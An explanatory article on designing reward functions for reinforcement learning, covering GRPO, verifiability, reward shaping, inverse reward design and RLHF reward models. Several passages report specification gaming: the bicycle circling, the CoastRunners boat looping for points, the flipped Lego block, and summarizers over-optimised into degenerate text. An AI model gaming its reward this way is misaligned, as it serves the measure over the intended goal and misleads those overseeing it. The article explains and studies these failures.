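# Designing rewards for tasks that cannot be checked automatically: is the reward harder than the reinforcement learning?

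## What a reward function is, and the claim that writing it is the hard part

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system attempts a task, and a procedure called the reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reinforcement learning late in training, after a model has learned to predict text.

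A few lines of code can serve as the reward function for arithmetic, or for a programming exercise that comes with tests. When the task is to give medical advice or write an essay or a business plan, someone first has to decide what a good result would be. Some researchers argue that these decisions, rather than the learning algorithm, now limit what reinforcement learning can do.

### One prompt, four attempts

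A language model given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the rule that determines those probabilities is called the policy. A complete reply is a trajectory. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses the field's standard terms: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and training seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. If only the finished reply is scored, the reward is zero at every token except the last.

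The policy samples its replies from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce different replies. Suppose it answers four times and gets 408, 398, 418 and 428. Only 408 is right, so a program that compares each result with the answer key returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.

An algorithm must now convert those rewards into changes to the policy. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each reply with the other replies to the same prompt:

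advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct reply therefore has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong reply has one of about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first reply and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. A cap on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, keep one batch of replies from distorting the policy. (The figure of 0.43 comes from dividing the squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do for a sample, gives 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

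In this basic form, GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage. Suppose the model reached 398 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 398. Only the addition is wrong, but training penalizes all three steps equally. This error partly averages out over many prompts, since correct steps appear more often in correct replies, but that takes a lot of training. Working out which actions led to the result is called the credit assignment problem. One approach, which DeepSeek also tried, is to score each step separately.

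The formula is the same whether the rewards come from a program, a doctor, a second language model or a random number generator.

| Source of the rewards | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks the answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| A judge sees clear differences | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4 |
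| A judge sees almost none | 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5025 | 0.0043 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

A judge here is a language model that scores replies. The judge's nearly tied scores in the bottom row produce exactly the same advantages as the program's clear-cut scores in the top row, because dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about how large the differences were. If the extra hundredth was noise, training will reinforce it as strongly as a real difference. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the replies are right or nearly all are wrong. If one reply in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all four replies score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

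Researchers have used this freedom to choose different rewards. DeepSeek scored its mathematical replies with a reward model, a separate model that had learned to predict whether an answer was correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula with a reward of 1 or 0 from a program that checks the answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) keeps GRPO as the algorithm and changes only the reward, which draws on experts' criteria in a field where no program can check the answers.

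### What a program can check

A task is verifiable if a fixed program can reliably check its result. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, gives as examples of such checks a unit test for code, an exact match with a known answer, and a score for overlap with a reference answer. The usual alternative to such a program is a learned model that approximates somebody's judgement.

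Many tasks can be checked automatically only in part. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which a model searches for flights and hotels and then writes an itinerary. Rules can check whether the trip stays within budget, respects the traveller's diet and avoids invented hotels, but not whether anyone would enjoy it. Even for these checks, a separate model must first convert the written itinerary into a structured form that the rules can read. Similarly, a program can compare the dose in a medical answer with a reference value, but it cannot easily tell whether a frightened patient will understand the explanation.

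When only part of a task can be checked, designers may be tempted to reward that part and hope the rest follows. Even a checkable reward can be a poor one. Verma uses only rewards computed by a program, yet reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), is the best-known statement of why checking matters. Many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He divides verifiability into five properties, which the table below applies to three tasks.

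| Property | A sum | A medical answer | A business plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | In part; doctors agree on some points and dispute others | In part; investors may agree on profit as the measure, but not on which plan will earn it |
| Fast to verify: seconds per solution | Yes | Minutes for a doctor's opinion, perhaps years for the effect on health | Years |
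| Scalable: many solutions at once | Yes | Only with many doctors, or a substitute for them | Hardly; each plan needs its own company |
| Low noise: the check tracks real quality | Yes | Doctors vary, and patients recover or worsen for other reasons | Luck and competitors affect the result |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | No, only right or wrong | Often | Yes, in money |

The sum lacks the last property, but this hardly matters in practice because averaging over many sums gives a graded score. Wei also uses addition as an example of a task with almost no asymmetry, since checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Sums are still ideal for training, so the check must take little work and be trustworthy, but it need not be easier than the task. The business plan has a better continuous measure than the sum, but this helps little because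 each measurement takes years.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most of the benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks and provides little evidence about how hard they would be to train on. Wei also calls the relationship "proportional" without giving units. The law is better read as a plausible rule of thumb about where progress comes fastest.

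Wei acknowledges that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for code. This preparation is work on the reward function, and much of the disagreement over the claim is about how verifiable such work can make a task.

### The claim and who holds it

The claim covers two decisions about what counts as a good outcome and how much credit each action deserves for it. Either can be easy while the other is hard. In the multiplication example, the outcome is beyond dispute, but people could disagree about how much credit each action deserves. A one-line slogan for a shop involves hardly any sequence of actions, so credit is easy to assign, but people may disagree about whether the slogan is good.

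Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, separates "the RL Problem" of maximising a given reward efficiently from "the Reward Problem" of where the reward comes from, and argues that the field has spent far too little effort on the second. His examples are celebrated successes. The Go program AlphaGo received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every other move. Even with this reward, its designers had to adopt a rule set that a computer could score, because rule sets for Go disagree in rare cases about who has won. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 shows how hard it is to tell which actions deserve credit for a win. Its designers rewarded a weighted mixture of game events that they thought led towards winning. When they rewarded only winning, training ran about ten times slower and partly stalled midway.

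Mathewson also answers the objection that algorithms deserve study in their own right, with simple rewards standing in for real ones. He replies that nobody can know that an algorithm works for any reward if its inventors have tested it only on rewards they wrote themselves. He is persuasive that the question is neglected, but that does not show it is difficult. The Dota experiment can instead be read as evidence that the algorithm used at the time was poor at assigning credit.

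Shunyu Yao, a colleague of Wei's, makes a bolder version of the claim. His 2025 essay *The Second Half* divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment in which the system acts, and the "priors", meaning whatever the system knows before training starts. Researchers long concentrated on the algorithm, but Yao concludes that it "might be the most trivial part" once a model has learned from vast amounts of text and can reason in words. One recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing and competition mathematics, and the important question becomes what to train for and how to measure it. The essay supports only part of the claim, though, because Yao gives the most credit to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text, which is neither the reward nor the algorithm.

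Together, these arguments suggest that writing the reward is the hard part because the algorithm carries over almost unchanged from one task to the next, while people have to define success for each new kind of task. Pan and colleagues also observe that methods for training on human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in algorithmic structure. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, describes progress as increasingly "bottlenecked by verification asymmetry", with rapid gains in mathematics and code and limited ones in research planning and strategy. Scale AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in that diagnosis.

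In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) takes the rival view that the scarce thing is usable experience, because a model cannot replay a court case or an election thousands of times. If he is right, even a model with a perfect reward function would still need an algorithm that learns from very little experience.

### What "harder" can mean in a test

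Researchers can test the claim by changing either the reward or the algorithm while holding the other fixed. In one sense, the choice that affects the results more is the more important one.

Wu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on TravelPlanner, changing one factor at a time. To test the reward, they used GRPO to train models of three sizes under four reward schemes. The first gave partial credit for every constraint met, the second gave credit only for categories in which every constraint was met, and the third gave credit only for a fully correct itinerary. The fourth began with partial credit and moved to all-or-nothing credit as training went on. The table gives the percentage of test itineraries that met every constraint. Model size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

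| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Partial credit | Whole categories | All or nothing | Partial, then all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3 billion | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7 billion | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |

Every scheme produced a large gain, and the choice among them changed the largest model's score by less than six points. The best scheme for the two smaller models was the worst for the largest one, so a designer could not just reuse the winning reward on a bigger model. On seven question-answering benchmarks outside the travel task, the largest model averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning. It averaged 36.7% after training with partial credit, the reward that had done best on travel, and 42.9% when trained instead with the scheme based on whole categories.

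All four rewards, however, use the same checks. The experiment varied how the rewards gave credit for a good itinerary, but not what counted as good. Its results therefore concern how to assign credit and have little bearing on how to decide what to want, which looks harder. The same is true of *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), which trained models to cope with misleading instructions. On simulated shopping and competition mathematics, it compared a reward for success with a reward for improvement over the same model working without instructions. Neither reward was consistently better, and the choice of training task seemed to matter more.

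A comparison in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) comes closer to varying the goal itself. On open-ended chat and creative writing, models trained with a reward model did substantially better than other groups' models, which were rewarded for word overlap with a reference answer or for meeting checklists. The underlying models were similar, but the training runs may have differed in more than the reward, which weakens the comparison.

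*CodeScout* (2026) used four reinforcement learning recipes with the same reward to train a model to find the parts of a code base relevant to a problem. Scores ranged from 47% to 55% for finding the right files and from 22% to 25% for finding the right functions. The paper concludes that the reward and the software around the model probably matter more than the algorithm. The experiment could not show this because it did not vary the reward. The eight-point spread for files is also wider than the spread Wu and colleagues found between rewards on their largest model. However, the two tasks use different measures, so comparing the spreads cannot show whether the reward or the algorithm matters more.

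Other results also suggest that elaborate algorithms add little. *JustRL* (2025) reports that plain training with fixed settings matched or beat more complicated methods on small models, using half the compute. Wu and colleagues found that algorithms designed for extra exploration helped their smaller models, while standard GRPO worked better for the larger ones. But the choice of algorithm can seem unimportant partly because the algorithms being compared already share the field's best ideas. In 2024, DeepSeek compared older methods using the same correctness rule as the reward, and learning from the model's current replies clearly beat learning from replies collected at the start.

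"Harder" can also mean taking more human effort, which neither kind of test measures. A reward that took a panel of doctors a year to write and one that took an engineer an afternoon may produce results that differ by a few points or not at all. Both tests also need a measure of success that is independent of the reward used in training. TravelPlanner's rules provide one. For medical advice or prose, researchers must choose one, often a reference judge, meaning one or more stronger language models kept out of training. Choosing the measure means deciding what counts as a good answer, so on the tasks where the claim matters most, testing a reward requires the same kind of judgement as writing it.

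## A simulated bicycle and a boat race: rewards written by hand

Success is easy to define when the task is to ride a bicycle to a marked spot, and a simulator can record whether the rider arrives. Researchers who tried to teach a program this task in the 1990s still struggled to write a reward that produced the right behaviour, because they also had to decide how much credit to give for progress along the way.

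### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program first to balance a simulated bicycle, and then to balance it while riding to a goal.

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a program that needed only a very simple reward to learn to balance a simulated bicycle. At each step the program received five numbers describing how the bicycle was leaning and how the handlebars were turning, then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres. After about 500 falls on average, the program could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

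Even this reward leaves a credit assignment problem. Randløv gives the example of a rider that turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and falls. Any of the three turns may have been the mistake, and one of them may have helped. The learning algorithm handled this with eligibility traces. Each action leaves a trace that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, and when a punishment arrives, the algorithm blames each action in proportion to what remains of its trace. With a half-life of 35 steps, which Randløv gives as typical, an action taken 70 steps before the fall gets a quarter of the blame that the last action gets. This crude rule suits balancing, where a mistake soon leads to a fall.

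Riding to a goal went worse. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theory of such rewards. The program earned a reward for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no punishment for the rest. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, so it was unlikely to fall while circling.

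The two researchers repaired the reward by penalising the program for heading away from the goal. The new reward worked, but not well. *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2003) reports that the researchers' program took 1,700 attempts to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time. Even then, it tended to ride in circles that drifted towards the goal, and it covered about seven kilometres to reach a point one kilometre away.

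### Why designers reward partial progress

Rewarding only arrival would have removed any incentive to circle, but it would also have given the program almost nothing to learn from. If the rider does nothing, Martin's simulated bicycle falls over after an average of 1.74 seconds, and the goal is a kilometre away. An untrained rider therefore gets the same score on every attempt, which gives training no direction, just as when every reply in a GRPO group scores zero.

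Randløv, Barto and Rosenstein (2000), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with a Local Control Algorithm*, describe a target even harder to hit by chance. Two rods hang end to end, and the task is to balance both upright. The motor at each joint is too weak to lift the rods directly, so the program must learn to swing them up. One obvious reward is −1 for every step spent away from the upright position and 0 for every step there. But the rods tend to fall away from that position, so random movements hardly ever bring them near it. The researchers call the task "effectively unlearnable" for a simple program with this reward.

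The usual remedy is reward shaping, adding small rewards for partial progress. Randløv and colleagues instead made the target bigger. They used standard control engineering to write a controller that could balance the rods once both were within about 43 degrees of upright, so the program only had to learn to swing them into that range. The range was an estimate, and the controller failed from some positions inside it. Rewarding entry alone would have encouraged the program to use those positions too. The researchers therefore gave 1 point for entering and took away 2 if the rods swung out again, so each failed entry lost a point overall. The combined system balanced the rods in fewer than 250 steps on average. The same controller took 1,651 steps when a fixed, chaotic swinging motion replaced the learned one.

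Some tasks don't need this kind of help. Randløv's article also describes a backgammon program by the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro, which played more than a million games against itself and came close to expert strength. Tesauro did not need to know which moves were good. Even random play eventually finishes a game, so every game produces a winner and a loser to learn from.

### Shaping without changing the best policy

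In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. For a journey, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

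on top of the task's own reward. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 they count in full, and the extra reward is just the change in potential.

Suppose a rider moves from distance 10 to distance 9 and back again. The table compares a bonus of 1 for each step closer with the potential-based reward, using γ = 1.

| Move | Bonus for approach alone | Potential-based reward |
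|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 9 | 1 | −9 − (−10) = 1 |
| From 9 back to 10 | 0 | −10 − (−9) = −1 |
| Whole loop | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

With the simple bonus, a rider can earn any amount of reward by repeating the loop. Klassen's version subtracts 1 for every move and gives 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1. A loop of one step forward and one step back then gains 1, so enough loops will outweigh the 100 for reaching the goal. If a step back also loses 3, the loop loses 2 in total, the same as with no bonus.

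The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain, however long the route. This is called a telescoping sum. The first term is the same for every policy because they all start in the same place. If the last term is zero, shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so it cannot change their ranking. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal, just as the best policy stays the best.

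When γ is below 1, the last term approaches zero as the attempt gets longer, provided the potentials stay within fixed limits. A single loop may then earn a little, about 0.2 for the loop in the table with γ = 0.99, but it also delays the rewards for approaching the goal, which reduces their discounted value by exactly the same amount. When γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state where no more rewards are available, and the designer can set that state's potential to zero.

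Because a fall also ends the attempt, this last condition means that it must lead to a final state with potential zero. A rider who falls at distance 8 therefore receives an extra reward of 0 − (−8) = 8 for falling. If two riders start at distance 10, one who reaches the goal collects 10 in small amounts, and one who falls at distance 8 also collects 10, with 2 on the way and 8 at the end. Any penalty for falling therefore has to come from the task's own reward. A designer who removes the 8 may still get a good rider, but loses the guarantee.

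The theorem also has a converse. If an extra reward does not have this form, some task exists in which it makes a worse policy look best. In *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, this result depends on being free to choose how actions lead from one state to another. Such a reward may therefore not do harm in a particular task, but a designer who uses one has to check.

The theorem leaves the choice of potential to the designer. The ideal potential is the total reward that the best policy would earn from each state, but a designer who knew those totals would have nearly solved the task already, so designers estimate them. Klassen describes a test on a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and an attempted step goes the intended way about 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough number of moves remaining, so a square ten steps away gets a potential of −12.5.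 In a harder version, the program had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had. Both estimates were easy to write because progress in these small worlds is easy to describe.

### The same bicycle with a different algorithm

Potential-based shaping can be built into either the reward or the learning algorithm. Many algorithms estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and those estimates need initial values. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a program whose initial estimates include the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Either way, the designer's knowledge helps the program find good behaviour sooner, so it is hard to say whether writing a potential is work on the reward or on the algorithm.

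Martin's results on the bicycle suggest that the algorithm deserves more credit. His program learned a model of how the bicycle moved and used it to improve a simple policy, in which each action was a weighted sum of measurements such as the lean and the angle to the goal. The reward penalized the bicycle for leaning and for pointing away from the goal. After 40 to 60 falls the program rode stably, and after one more ride it went almost straight to the goal every time. This reward was not potential-based, but it gave no incentive to circle, because a circling rider would have spent much of each lap pointing the wrong way.

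Martin changed the reward as well as the algorithm, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. In a more informative test, he chose the policy's weights at random, with no learning, and between 0.3% and 0.55% of the resulting riders consistently reached the goal. More than half of those took a path within 1% of the length of the best reported solutions. For this kind of policy, trying a few hundred riders and keeping one that arrives would have been enough, with no shaping. Whether random behaviour "almost never" reaches a goal depends partly on how the designer sets up the policy. This method would not work for the two rods, because no weighted sum of this kind can bring them upright from every position.

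### The boat

The bicycle's designers rewarded it for reaching the goal, which was what they wanted it to do. The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had no such reward. OpenAI was training programs to play CoastRunners, a racing game in which players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

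The trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

In OpenAI's account, the score was the boat's whole reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from DeepMind, instead describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That would make the flaw the same as the bicycle's, and a potential-based bonus would fix it. But if the score was the whole reward, such a bonus would not have helped. If the designers had turned the points for targets into changes in potential, every policy would have earned the same total and the boat would have had nothing to learn. If they had kept the score and added a potential based on the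 distance to the finish line, circling would still have earned more than finishing the race. The theorem preserves the best policy under the main reward, and here the main reward was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers wanted.

A better reward for a boat race is easy to suggest in hindsight, but some tasks are hard to specify even when the designer focuses on the goal itself. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, conditions that are obvious but easy to forget.

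Krakovna and colleagues blame such failures on the description of the task rather than the algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. This is a good argument that rewards matter more as algorithms improve. Their collection of about 60 examples is weaker evidence of how hard rewards are to write, since it contains only failures. OpenAI acknowledges in its account that imperfect proxies often work well.

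### Writing rewards by trial and error

Designers often write a reward, train a program, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. Mistakes in this process are common enough that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, set out to diagnose typical ones in rewards for self-driving cars. They consider the lessons relevant to performance measures in general.

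In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues ran computational experiments and observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. Both produced evidence that designers can fit a reward too closely to one algorithm, so that it works well with the algorithm and settings used to develop it but may work badly with others. This makes it harder to compare the difficulty of reward design and reinforcement learning, because some of the work of adjusting a reward may be compensating for an algorithm's quirks.

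The experts also tended to judge each situation by itself, although reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward over time. Suppose a simulated animal needs both food and water, and the designer wants it to be well fed. A reward of 1 for each step when it is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but has water, and 0 otherwise ranks the three situations sensibly. But an animal that travels between food and water, and is fed for 40 of every 100 steps and earns nothing in the other 60, scores 40, while one that stays beside the water and never eats scores 50.

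### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, written with particular conditions in mind, rather than take it literally. In one of their examples, the designer of a robot that must cross different kinds of terrain thinks only about grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, to which the written reward gives an arbitrary value.

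The method starts with a range of possible true rewards and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the conditions they had in mind. If those conditions included no lava, the written reward is equally likely whether the designer would value a square of lava at −10, 0 or +10. The calculation therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about the value of lava as it was before it saw the reward.

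Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square saves three points of travel. Compared with the safe route, it gains −7, 3 or 13 points under the three possibilities. If they are equally likely, the average gain is 3, and a robot that maximizes the average will drive in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the method with cautious planning, which gives extra weight to the bad possibilities. A robot that plans for the worst case will go around the lava, but it will also go around a new kind of terrain that is safe, so someone must still decide how much caution is worthwhile.

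The designer must also supply the list of possible rewards, their initial probabilities and a description of the original conditions. The robot's measurements must distinguish lava from dirt. The method would not have helped the boat, which failed in the same game its designers had chosen the reward for. If the robot assumes that a written reward leads to good behaviour under the original conditions, it will infer that the designers wanted the boat to circle.

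OpenAI suggested three other remedies. A program could imitate people playing the game, since most of them try to finish the race. It could learn from many other games that races usually have a finish line, but it might also learn that driving off the road hardly matters and apply this where the stakes are higher. Or people could watch the program's attempts and rate them. The researchers thought a very small amount of this feedback, which anyone who has seen a race could have given, might have stopped the boat from circling.

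## Summaries and chat replies: rewards learned from human comparisons

People can usually say which of two summaries is better, even if they could not write a formula for a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect thousands of these choices, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores as the reward.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method at OpenAI to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They told their raters to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post and was clear, accurate and short, but warned that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". A formula would need such rules. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Its scores matched the raters'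 preferences on about 57% of pairs from models that had learned to imitate human summaries, but on only about 50% of pairs from the models trained with human feedback, which is no better than chance.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each reply has a score r and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

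P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function. The reward model is trained to reduce the loss −log P on each comparison, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Logarithms here and below are natural.

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that A wins | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
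| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the average loss is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.58 for a gap of 1 and 0.86 for a gap of 3, so training settles on a gap of about 1. Each rater only chose between A and B, but the model can learn the size of the gap from how often they disagreed. If everyone picked A, a larger gap would always reduce the loss.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

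### How often raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Even so, two raters chose the same summary only 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed together.

These figures limit how well a reward model can predict one person's choice. Suppose every pair has a better summary, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.72 when p is about 0.83. A reward model that always picked the better summary would therefore match a single rater only about 83% of the time. On news articles, the larger reward model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, about as often as raters agreed with one another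 (66.9%).

If disagreements are mistakes, collecting more votes on each pair will remove most of them. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three raters should agree with a researcher of equal skill about 78% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. But the expected agreement is the same if nobody makes mistakes and 83% of people prefer one summary while 17% prefer the other, in which case a majority vote hides the minority's preference.

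In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagreed in two collections of comparisons, mostly of replies to real users' requests. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In samples the researchers examined by hand, differing preferences about the amount of detail contributed to about 40% of the disagreements, and ambiguous requests contributed to about 20%. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% in one collection and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement therefore came from taste or vague requests.

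A Bradley-Terry model should give two replies nearly equal scores when raters split evenly. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not do this reliably. When raters agreed, one leading model gave the reply it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred, and the average was still 76% when most raters had called the pair a tie. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's did not fix this. Predicting a range of scores for each reply made it easier to tell contested pairs from agreed ones, but someone must still decide what a chatbot should do when its users want different things.

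*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers range from stable preferences to responses with no preference behind them, because the task requires an answer either way. Better data collection can still help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when people and language models together checked the comparisons under clear guidelines, although some preferences remained "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

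### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model that had learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then trained the summarizer with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. The reward for a summary was

reward model's score − β × log(new probability of the summary ÷ its original probability)

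The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. If training has made a summary about 7.4 times as likely, the logarithm is 2 and the penalty is 2β. The average of this logarithm over the new policy's summaries is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty preserves some variety in the summaries and keeps them similar to those the reward model was trained on.

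Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate people, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter version of the model trained this way, it was about 65% after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of that version's advantage over imitation.

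The study also compared rewards and methods separately. To compare rewards, the researchers used best-of-n, which generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when ROUGE scored the summaries than when the reward models did. To compare methods, the researchers tested best-of-n against PPO, and raters judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality at the same average reward. The reward mattered more than the method on this task, but ROUGE is a weak baseline, and a comparison between two good reward models might have shown a smaller difference.

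This reward also took thousands of hours of raters' time. The researchers could not put the same effort into collecting excellent summaries for a model to imitate, so the study cannot show that comparisons were the best use of that time.

Optimizing too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse. The researchers gradually weakened the KL penalty while training against an earlier reward model, and asked raters to judge the results. Quality rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. The main models had KL divergences of 14 and 18. A model with a divergence of about 250 summarized a post from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a plea for help. Its summaries of different posts used the same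 misspelt "postponees". They still gave the rough gist, which may be part of why the reward model scored them highly.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracing this rise and fall precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimized against the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

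They measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is usually calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 60,000 replies gives a KL divergence of about 10 and a d of about 3.2. Two curves fitted the gold scores well, with the starting policy's score set to zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

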